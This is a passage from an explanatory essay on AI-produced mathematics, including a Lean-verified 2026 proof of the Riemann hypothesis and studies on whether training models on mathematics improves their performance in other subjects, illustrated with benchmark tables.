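The formula also shows that a better model can help where no perfect verifier exists. If training raised p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, then with a false-pass rate of 1 percent, the share of accepted answers that were right would rise from about 1 percent to about half. So a model that brought better judgement from mathematics to biology could be far more useful there, even if biologists' methods of checking didn't improve.

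Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this problem in code written by models. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each task in a programming benchmark and used the benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier. They then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to see which accepted programs worked. Weaker models produced more false passes. For some of them, the programs that passed the ordinary tests were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so these models could not match GPT-4o however many attempts they made.

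Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a value of 1 to each correct program that passed the tests and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed. The best number of attempts was often fewer than ten, even when computing was free. If a model has failed the tests several times on the same task, the task is probably hard for it, and the next program to pass is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a wrong answer was larger than the value of a right one, it was sometimes best for a weak model not to try at all. If the penalty is four times that value, for example, accepting answers is worthwhile only when more than 80 percent of them are right. The best number of attempts would probably be different for the much stronger models of 2026, but the same calculation applies to them.

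Even a perfect verifier helps only if p is large enough for the model to find a proof in a feasible number of attempts. If p were one in a trillion trillion, a model could run for years without producing a proof that Lean accepts. Nearly all possible strings of Lean code are worthless, so the model must already be good at guessing which steps to try. People can improve its chances by suggesting promising approaches. The Riemann proof needed both a model that guessed well and guidance from people.

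### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the other zeros are complex numbers with a real part of exactly ½. This would limit how irregular the prime numbers can be. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives an example in which a standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is off by only 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, the error can never grow much faster than the square root of the number one has counted to.

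Levent Alpöge had been planning for this problem since he was a student. He started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov counted the solutions of an equation by constructing a function that was zero many times over at every solution. The function could have only a limited number of zeros, which limited the number of solutions. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, the calculus that Stepanov used doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found a substitute in a long chain of transformations called theta lifts.

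The new proof relies heavily on divisibility. A nonzero whole number divisible by 1,000 must be at least 1,000 in size. The proof constructs objects that are highly divisible but limited in size, and the conflict between these properties helps control the error in counting primes. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* attributes this explanation to Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who set out the argument in 15 steps.

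Reports differ slightly on who did what. Hindustan Times credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with working out its required length. Freedom Bunker credits Claude with the chain itself, after Alpöge had steered the work towards the right setting. Both rely on Alpöge's four-page note, in which he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". So Alpöge contributed substantially, especially in choosing the approach, but he could not have vouched for the whole proof himself. A timeline that he says Claude compiled covers six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November 2026.

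He released the proof only as Lean code. He later apologised for joking that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, a figure some news reports repeated as fact, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces a joint statement by the Lean and mathlib communities explaining why they trusted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same exported proof. Volunteers then put the statement in a separate file that depended only on mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that this was exactly the statement Alpöge had proved. Several proof checkers accepted the exported proof, including some that outsiders had written in other programming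 languages. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. The exported file can't run any code, so nothing hidden in the original files could have interfered with the checkers.

People needed to understand only the final statement and the definitions it uses, and the checkers verified the rest of the 17 million lines. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled and passed a further check with a program called lean4lean. Some repeat checks were still running on 22 November, but those already finished had found no errors. A bug like the one in the Collatz case would now have to get past every checker in the same way, which is very unlikely. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions, though not for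 wider classes of functions.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic researchers, again working with Claude, released a version with 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. They also produced a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Root.cz reports that the short version keeps the five main theorems and has passed independent checks. Two accounts in ordinary mathematical language soon followed, running to 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but AI did much of the writing and no one has fully reviewed them. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told reporters he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understood it.

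Outsiders still know little about how Claude found the proof. Alpöge's announcement didn't identify the version of Claude he used, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, and later reports say only that it was an internal one. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many attempts failed or what the computing cost, so nobody outside the company can estimate p. It is also unclear how much Lean guided the search and how much it only confirmed afterwards, which matters for Marcus's claim that the proof depended on Lean. If Claude worked out most of the argument before Lean checked any of it, Lean did more to make the proof credible than to help Claude find it.

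### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean can't detect when a formal statement differs from the claim people have in mind. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 audit in which only about 43 percent of the statements that AI had proved in Lean were faithful to the intended claim. So even if a proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, more than half of the proofs it accepts may not prove the intended claim.

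A small omission in a Lean definition can turn a famous open problem into an easy exercise. VP and VNP are two classes of polynomials, expressions such as x² + 3xy. Roughly, VP contains those that a computer can calculate in few steps, while VNP also seems to contain much harder ones. Whether the two classes differ is one of the main open problems in theoretical computer science. Both definitions limit the degree of the polynomials, meaning how high their powers can go. If someone writing the Lean code forgets the limit for VP but keeps it for VNP, the classes differ for a trivial reason. A computer can calculate x raised to the power 2ⁿ in n steps by repeated squaring, so this polynomial would belong to VP, but its degree is far too high for VNP. Lean would correctly accept a proof that "VP" and "VNP" as written in the code are different, but the real problem would remain open.

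Prove2Me tries to catch such mistakes by having people approve the main statement and its definitions before agents start work. A separate AI agent that hasn't seen the original text translates the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation with the original. In one example, about an Erdős problem, the translation showed that the code also covered the case n = 0 and didn't require two sets of numbers to be related. This helps people who can't read Lean, but the translating agent can make mistakes too.

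A proof can also assume too much. In an archived discussion, members of the Lean community mention changed theorem statements and extra axioms as typical faults in dubious proofs. Extra axioms can be legitimate if the author discloses them. On 29 November a group called Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's method to a broader family of zeta functions. Root.cz reports that an independent check confirmed that the code compiles and relies on exactly three outside results, which the group had declared as axioms. People still have to check that those axioms match the published theorems, so the extension is less certain than the original proof.

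OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations is harder to assess. In September 2026 the company announced that its agents had shown that a fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time under certain conditions. According to Hindustan Times, the result was for a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted papers on related equations the same day. Anders Hansen of Cambridge thinks OpenAI's Lean code contains a valid solution, but not the one in the company's paper. If he is right, the theorem is true but the paper doesn't reliably explain why. His opinion is weaker evidence than the checks on the Riemann proof.

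Many of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* noted in November that confirming the solutions could take some time. The three withdrawals don't give us an error rate for the rest, since a manuscript may not have been withdrawn only because nobody has read it closely. At least one claim has gained support from elsewhere. OpenAI reported progress on the Riemann hypothesis, claiming a region where the zeta function has no zeros. Alpöge's theorem implies that this claim is true, but not that OpenAI's proof of it is correct.

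### Results that didn't need Lean

AI has also produced important mathematics without a formal checker. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in Lean. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard, each solving five of the six problems in ordinary language. People marked these solutions without Lean or an AI marker, although laboratories can also train models to mark such proofs.

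One example from research is the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. It asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, mathematicians checked an AI-generated counterexample themselves, and a formal proof seems to have followed. According to a post apparently written by Buzzard and reproduced by skybrian-links, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced on 26 June that he had steered ChatGPT to a complete formalisation of "the Erdős counterexample", probably the same result. Only a year earlier, the post's author had thought that formalising some of the advanced number theory in this area was a fantasy.

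In these cases the models found correct proofs without Lean checking their final answers, so their ability can't consist only of making huge numbers of guesses and using Lean to find the correct ones. They may still have acquired that ability by training on problems with checkable answers. Mathematicians could check the solutions themselves because there were only a few. They can spend weeks on one remarkable counterexample, but not on each of several thousand attempts, most of them wrong.

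## Training models on mathematics and testing them elsewhere

Several groups tested for transfer in 2025 and 2026 by training base models on mathematics alone and then testing them on other tasks. They used open models, which anyone can download and train further. Most of the groups found some improvement outside mathematics, but they disagree about how large it is, which subjects benefit and whether the mathematics training caused it.

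### A survey of open models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that developers had already trained to reason better. They used three groups of four tests:

- Mathematics: competition and olympiad problems.
- Other reasoning: the science questions of GPQA, programming (LiveCodeBench), planning (ACPBench) and exam questions for healthcare specialists (HeadQA).
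- Everyday language: answering questions about a passage (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), following exact instructions (IFEval) and spotting made-up facts (HaluEval).

They then calculated a "transferability index" for each model, which compares its progress outside mathematics with its progress in mathematics:

relative gain on a test = (new score − base score) ÷ base score

transferability index = 100 × average relative gain on the other tests ÷ average relative gain in mathematics

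If a model's scores rose by 20 percent in mathematics and 5 percent elsewhere, its index would be 25. A negative index means the model improved in mathematics and got worse elsewhere.

SFT and RLVR models differed most on everyday language. All nine SFT models in the published results had a negative index there, from −3.1 to −166.3, while five of the six RLVR models had a positive one. The two groups overlapped on the other reasoning tests. Among models with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the RLVR model had an index of 15.8, and the three SFT models had 13.4, 16.0 and 16.8. Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning consistently transfers better, but their survey doesn't really support this for reasoning tests.

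The survey can't isolate the effect of mathematics either, because the models had different starting points and some were also trained on other subjects. For example, the two General-Reasoner models, which each had the highest index in their group on the other reasoning tests, were trained on 232,000 examples that included chemistry and business.

### The same mathematics taught in two ways

Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison, training Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, a base model with 14 billion parameters, on 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. For the SFT version, a larger Qwen model wrote solutions, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer. They then trained the smaller model to imitate these solutions in one and a half passes through the set. For the RLVR version, they used only the final answers. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and they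 used GRPO to adjust the model over 140 training steps.

| Test (scores in percent) | Base model | After SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (easier competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
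| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The RLVR model improved on all eight tests outside mathematics. Its gain of 15 points on GPQA is the best evidence here of far transfer, because its RLVR training used only mathematics. The SFT model gained nearly as much on GPQA but got worse at programming, healthcare and every test in the everyday group. Medicine benefited much less than GPQA's mixture of sciences, as the healthcare score rose by only 2.6 points after RLVR and fell by 2.8 after SFT.

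The RLVR model's results in the table show how the index is calculated. Its relative gains on the four mathematics tests were 328, 309, 45 and 21 percent, an average of 175.9 percent. Its gains on the everyday tests were 182, 9, 1 and 14 percent, an average of 51.6 percent. The index is the second average as a percentage of the first, which is 29.3.

Most of that comes from one test, CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Because the starting score was so low, this counts as a gain of 182 percent. Without CoQA the index would be 4.6. The planning test has a similar effect on the index for other reasoning, supplying 87 percent of the total gain in that group. Huan and colleagues give that index as 79.6, although their scores work out at 83.9. The base score on the planning test's multiple-choice questions was only 10.7, which suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in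 the required form. Learning to use that form is much easier than learning to plan.

The index can also mislead because it divides by the gain in mathematics, so the raw scores are a better guide. Huan and colleagues trained a second SFT model on solutions that the larger model had written without its long "thinking" stage. On everyday language, this model lost an average of 45 percent of its base score, while the first SFT model lost 65 percent. Yet the second model's index was worse, at −250 compared with −41, because its mathematics had improved much less.

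### How much the training changed the model

To see why the two methods had such different side effects, Huan and colleagues gave the same questions to the base model and the trained models and recorded the activity in each layer. They reduced these measurements to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and measured how far training had moved the average position.

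The distance was smaller after RLVR than after SFT on mathematics questions (8.5 versus 19.2) and on other reasoning questions (3.5 versus 6.7). On everyday language tests, the distances were nearly equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, but the RLVR model averaged 53.2 percent and the SFT model only 21.1. So the distance doesn't explain the gap in scores on everyday language, where the two methods differed most.

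Their analysis of output tokens is more informative. For each token a trained model wrote, they checked how highly the base model would have ranked it as the next token. On average, a token's rank shifted by about one place after RLVR and by more than ten after SFT on the solutions without a thinking stage.

In one example, the task was to write a resignation email to a boss. RLVR had changed the ranking of only 14 tokens in the reply, mostly ones that suited the task. SFT had changed 158, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively". SFT had apparently led the model to handle a simple email the way it handles difficult mathematics problems, which would help to explain its poor scores at following instructions.

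### Whether supervised fine-tuning had a fair test

Two later studies argue that SFT did badly because the researchers hadn't used enough of it. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3-14B on solutions written by the same larger model, this time to about 20,000 problems. After one pass through the set, they found the same strong mathematics and weak transfer. When they continued for eight passes, several scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and finished well above where they had started. GPQA rose from 44.1 to 63.3 percent, programming from 37.5 to 55.1, and following instructions from 64.2 to 68.9.

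Repetition seems to have mattered more than variety. With the same number of training steps, training on 2,500 problems eight times led to a GPQA score of 59.9, while training on 20,000 problems once led to 46.8. The quality of the solutions also mattered. When Ren and colleagues used a public set with poorer solutions, the GPQA score fell to 38.4 and the programming score to 20.4, both below the base model's. However, models trained on good solutions became more willing to produce harmful content.

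Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared the amount of data that RLVR and SFT receive. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model, on mathematics. RLVR raised the model's average score on twelve general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8 percent, a larger gain than ordinary SFT produced, but RLVR used eight attempts per problem and SFT used one.

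The researchers then trained a model with SFT on as many attempts as RLVR had used, about 138,000, and the two methods performed similarly. About 98,000 of those attempts had wrong final answers, but including them helped, perhaps because many contained correct steps.

The best mixture did better than RLVR, but 90 percent of it came from the model that had already been through RLVR. The model trained with SFT may have learned reasoning habits that RLVR had produced, in which case SFT isn't a full substitute for RLVR. Still, both studies are good evidence that models can do more than memorise when they learn from worked solutions. Training on mathematics can improve scores outside mathematics with either method, and the choice of solutions and the length of training can matter as much as the method.

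### Which subjects gain from which

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested whether training a model on science improves its mathematics, as well as the reverse. They used GURU, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in six fields. They took 3,000 problems from each field, trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5 on each set, and tested every copy on all six fields. They did this with both the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions.

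Models improved at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other fields. They improved little at logic puzzles, predicting what a piece of code will do, or answering questions about tables unless they were trained on those tasks directly. The researchers think this is because base models' training data contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any RLVR brings out knowledge the models already have. If so, much of the transfer is elicitation, and fields that appear less in the base model's training data would need training of their own. This is discouraging for narrow scientific specialities with a small literature.

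Training in other fields raised scores on easy programming and mathematics tests much more than on hard ones. A separate experiment compared training on a full range of mathematics problems with training on a harder selection. The harder selection raised the AIME score from 15.8 to 21.7 percent but lowered the score on a basic programming test from 82.3 to 73.1. On a hard programming test, the two selections produced similar scores, 11.1 and 10.7. Making mathematics training harder therefore doesn't necessarily increase its benefits in other fields.

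Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *When Domains Interact* with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter base model. They used 5,000 problems from each of four fields and trained for 15 passes. The logic problems were about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles came from a collection of 36 types. The table shows the change in percentage points during training.

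| Trained on | Mathematics | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on almost any subject improved performance in mathematics. Puzzles about liars and truth-tellers helped nearly as much as mathematics problems did. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also found that a model could improve on hard mathematics tests after training only on puzzles. Training on mathematics helped much less with other subjects, and it was the least useful of the four subjects for science. It raised the score on GPQA, a science test, from 10.7 to 19.6 percent, still below the 25 percent expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

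Yang and colleagues then trained models on two subjects in succession. A model trained only on science scored 38.3 percent on GPQA. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 40.8 percent, so the mathematics may have helped slightly. When the mathematics came after the science, the score fell to 25.4 percent, close to guessing. The same mathematics training therefore raised an untrained model's science score but erased nearly half of a science-trained model's gain. Training on science and then mathematics also led to a lower mathematics score, 77.8 percent instead of 82.8.

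Mixing the subjects avoided most of the damage. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 80.4 percent in mathematics, 40.0 in science and 95.4 in logic. One trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored 78.2 in mathematics, 27.0 in science and 63.8 in logic. Commercial laboratories can mix subjects too, so this kind of forgetting may not be a serious obstacle in practice. But it does mean that transfer from mathematics depends on what the model has already learned and what it is trained on next.

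### From mathematics to open-ended requests

The tests described so far all have answer keys or other mechanical checks. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, included tests with neither. To separate the effect of the training problems from the effect of the scoring, they trained copies of Qwen3-4B on 5,000 prompts each and kept the rest of the training recipe nearly the same. The prompts were competition mathematics, academic questions from the web (mostly science and engineering) or open-ended chat requests. They scored responses either by comparing the final answer with a key or by using a reward model, which judged the whole response without seeing the right answer.

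The tests of open-ended ability were AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which another model compares responses to a wide range of requests. The score is how often the trained model wins.

| Training prompts and scoring | MATH500 | GPQA | Programming | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.6 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8 | 43.4 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
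| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 49.0 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Academic questions, answer key | 77.6 | 38.9 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Academic questions, reward model | 78.6 | 45.5 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

For mathematics and programming, neither the prompts nor the scoring made much difference. The model trained only on chat requests did almost as well on MATH500 as the one trained on mathematics, though somewhat worse on the hardest competition problems. Training on just 1,000 chat requests raised the MATH500 score to 76.4. So few chats probably didn't teach the model much mathematics, which makes these gains look mostly like the elicitation of abilities it already had.

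On open-ended requests, however, training on mathematics with an answer key raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9 percent, while training on chat requests with a reward model raised it to 61.2. The largest gains required both the chat requests and the reward model. Switching from the answer key to the reward model on mathematics prompts added only 4.4 points, since competition problems leave little room for responses to differ in anything but the final answer. A model trained on 46 times as many academic questions with answer keys reached only 30.3.

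This supports a modest version of the sceptical argument, because training on checkable answers helped with open-ended work but fell well short of the possible improvement. However, the tests resemble the reward used in chat training. A reward model predicts which responses people prefer, and AlpacaEval uses another model to pick the better response, so training with the first unsurprisingly improves scores on the second. When Yin and colleagues switched to a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model still beat the mathematics-trained one, but its lead fell from 31 points to 13.

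These requests are also not much like open-ended science. Writing a helpful reply is a different skill from interpreting an ambiguous experiment, and people can like a response that is wrong. The results are therefore better evidence about training a good assistant than about training a good biologist.

### Why the studies disagree

GPQA appears in most of these studies, which makes it possible to compare them directly.

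| Study | Base model | Training on mathematics | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | SFT, eight passes | 44.1 | 63.3 |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | RLVR | 42.6 | 57.7 |
| Ren and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | SFT, eight passes | 39.7 | 48.5 |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | RLVR | 40.9 | 43.4 |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | RLVR | 43.4 | 43.4 |
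| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | RLVR | 10.7 | 19.6 |

Model size is one possible explanation. The 14-billion-parameter models gained 15 to 19 points, and the smaller ones gained 0 to 9. Ren and colleagues, who used the same solutions for models of different sizes, also found that stronger models transferred more. If that trend continues, the much larger commercial models might benefit more from mathematics than any model in the table. But the runs differed in other ways too. The two large RLVR and SFT runs used four to nine times as many problems as the 4-billion-parameter runs, and Yin and colleagues limited each response to 3,072 tokens, which leaves less room for long reasoning.

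The same base model, Qwen3-4B, scored 43.4 percent in one study and 10.7 percent in the other, a far bigger difference than mathematics training made in either. Random guessing would score about 25 percent, so the 10.7 probably means the model often failed to give an answer that the marking program could read. Some of the improvement to 19.6 percent may therefore be due to better formatting.

Formatting may also explain part of the other gains. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, three of the twelve general tests account for about four-fifths of the average improvement from RLVR. One of them, MMLU-Pro, covers many academic subjects and offers up to ten options per question. The base model scored 9.2 percent on it and the trained model 45.7 percent. On two tests where the base model scored 35 to 40 percent, the gains were 0.1 and 3.5 points. If training had greatly increased the model's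 knowledge of academic subjects, its scores would probably have risen more evenly.

In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), the base model scored only 13 percent on MATH500, largely because it did not follow the instructions for presenting answers. SFT on a different mathematical task raised the score to 55 percent. On grade-school word problems, where the base model already presented its answers correctly, SFT did not improve its score of 83 percent, while RLVR raised it to 88 percent.

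But formatting can't explain all of the gains. Yin and colleagues sorted the base model's mistakes on MATH500 and found that only 1.8 percent of its answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format. Training on either mathematics or chat reduced mistakes in reasoning from 26.6 percent of answers to about 20 percent. The base models used by Huan and Ren already scored over 40 percent on GPQA, so they were answering most questions in a readable form, and their gains are harder to attribute to formatting.

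Base models of similar size can also respond differently to the same training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used Huan's mathematics problems to train Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. With RLVR, both improved in mathematics, but on many other tests one improved and the other got worse. With SFT, Gemma got worse on every test outside mathematics. The worked solutions used for SFT came from a larger Qwen model, so they were probably closer to how Qwen3-14B already wrote than to how Gemma did.

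Most of the other studies rely mainly on Qwen, which is a serious limitation. Qwen models were trained on a lot of mathematics, and Cheng, Hao and colleagues note that earlier researchers could improve Qwen's mathematics even with random or incorrect rewards, which worked much less well on other model families. If such rewards can help, an improvement after RLVR doesn't show that the model learned from the content of the problems.

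At least one result suggests that mathematics training does more than elicit abilities the base model already has. Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen 1,024 attempts at each problem in BoxNet, a non-mathematical task from a collection of reasoning exercises. Qwen solved 34 percent of the problems at least once before mathematics training and 51 percent afterwards. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent. The trained model therefore solved some problems that the base model had failed on all 1,024 attempts. The base model might still have solved them with more attempts, and on mathematics problems the trained model usually solved fewer than the base model with 1,024 attempts each.

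### Whether mathematics deserves the credit

Comparing a mathematics-trained model with its base model shows the effect of the training, but not whether the mathematics caused it. Any training that encourages a model to reason at length and finish with a clear answer might have the same effect. Researchers also need to compare the mathematics-trained model with one that received an equal amount of training on something else.

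Studies that train models on mathematics and test them in other subjects have found little special benefit from mathematics. In Yang's experiment, training on mathematics improved science scores less than training on logic or puzzles did. In Yin's, training on mathematics left the GPQA score at 43.4 percent, while training on chat requests raised it to 49.0. Yin used GPQA's hardest set, which has only 198 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 7 points either way and the difference may be chance. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on solutions to Countdown, a simple game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and its GPQA score rose from 44.1 to 53.0 percent. With real mathematics problems the score was 63.3, so richer mathematical content does seem to have helped in that case.

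The final GURU models provide some evidence on the other side. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model trained mainly on mathematics, scored 55.7 percent on GPQA. The GURU model of the same size, trained on all six fields, scored 50.6 percent. Open-Reasoner-Zero also did better on a second, broader science test. However, different teams trained the two models with different amounts of data, so this isn't a controlled comparison. At 7 billion parameters, the order on GPQA reversed.

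These results are compatible with Bubeck's hope that mathematics teaches careful reasoning, and also with the simpler view that mathematics is a convenient source of practice problems and that others would do. The distinction may hardly matter to a laboratory, since mathematics problems are plentiful and easy to mark, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether more training on mathematics will keep improving models in other sciences. If mathematics mainly brings out abilities that a model already has, then once it has done so, training on harder theorems may do little to improve the model's performance in biology.

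The models in these experiments were all much weaker than those behind the mathematical results of 2026. They had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the experiments mostly trained them for a few hundred steps or fewer, while a commercial laboratory can train far larger models for much longer. Longer training might strengthen the transfer, or it might weaken the transfer by specialising the model. The results for harder problems and for training order suggest that specialisation is a real risk.

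The science tests are limited too. GPQA is multiple choice, mixes physics and chemistry with biology, and includes many questions that need calculation, so the total could rise a lot without the model getting any better at biology. A higher score counts against the claim that a model gains nothing in a science unless it trains with a checker in that science. But because GPQA has an answer key, a higher score is almost no evidence that a model is better at choosing a hypothesis or interpreting a surprising result, which are the tasks where sceptics expect the most trouble.

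### Correlations between benchmark scores

Among finished models, those that are good at mathematics are usually good at other things too. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that a few underlying dimensions accounted for nearly all the differences in benchmark scores among about a hundred public models. The largest was a kind of general ability. The research group Epoch AI found a similar general factor in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025).

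Such correlations are useful for prediction, since a new model that does very well in mathematics will probably also do better than older models on science questions. But they are weak evidence of transfer, because larger models trained on more data tend to be better at everything. Suppose a company trains a small, a medium and a large model on mathematics and biology separately. They score 40, 60 and 80 percent in mathematics and 30, 50 and 70 percent in biology. These scores correlate perfectly, even if training in one subject did not improve performance in the other. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, general ability rises predictably with the amount of computing used in training.

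Model size can strongly affect how closely mathematics and science scores appear to be linked. In their final tests, Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared seven models that all started from Qwen2.5, four with 7 billion parameters and three with 32 billion. Across all seven, models that scored higher on MATH500 also tended to score higher on GPQA (a correlation of 0.57). Among the four smaller models alone, those better at mathematics tended to be worse at science (−0.65). With AIME in place of MATH500, the correlation among the same four is +0.97, although their AIME scores differ by less than two points. Four models are far too few to settle anything, but the apparent link depends heavily on which models and tests one includes.

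Epoch AI's analysis also found a second factor after accounting for general ability. Some models, typically versions of Claude, were relatively good at long tasks that use software tools and relatively weak at mathematics and understanding images. Models of similar overall strength can therefore be good at quite different things, and a likely reason is the laboratory's choice of training data.

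## What carries over from mathematics and what does not

Training on mathematics could raise a model's scores in other subjects by teaching it useful habits, such as checking its steps, or by making it better at using knowledge it already had. The model might also just keep its old abilities, which can look like transfer when it is compared with a model that lost them under another training method. None of these effects would teach the model new facts about drugs or proteins.

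### Habits of work

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked for four habits in models' written reasoning: checking results, backtracking when an approach fails, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. They tested the models on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

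Two small base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the problems and Llama about 30 percent. Even before the training, Qwen often checked its work and backtracked, whereas Llama rarely did.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed them. They fine-tuned Llama on these solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning, and Llama caught up with Qwen. It did just as well when all the example solutions were wrong, so the improvement didn't come from seeing correct answers. Llama stayed at 30 to 35 percent when the examples contained meaningless filler of the same length, so writing more wasn't enough to produce the improvement.

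Llama could also learn the four habits from web pages about mathematics. After further training on pages selected and processed to bring out those habits, it improved at Countdown as quickly as Qwen. This is transfer, but only from mathematical text to an arithmetic game.

Reinforcement learning strengthened the habits that helped in Countdown and weakened others. When the examples showed checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards, Llama came to do more of the first two and less of the last two. That suits Countdown, where a little arithmetic can test any idea. A biologist planning a year of experiments may need subgoals more than quick checks, so practice on one kind of problem could weaken a habit that another kind requires.

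Gandhi and colleagues chose Countdown partly because it requires little knowledge, and they didn't test the habits outside mathematics. Habits can also carry over where they don't help. When Huan and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model for a resignation email, it filled the email with "Wait" and "Alternatively".

### Old abilities or new ones

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen habits that appear in a model's successful attempts, so it may add little that the base model couldn't already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to the limit of what the model can do.

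Training can raise a model's chance of solving one problem and lower its chance of solving another. Suppose a test has two problems, A and B, and a base model has a 20 percent chance of solving A on each attempt and a 1 percent chance of solving B. Training makes the model much better at A, but it stops trying the approach that solves B.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 1 attempt | 20% | 1% | 10.5% |
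| Trained model, 1 attempt | 90% | 0% | 45% |
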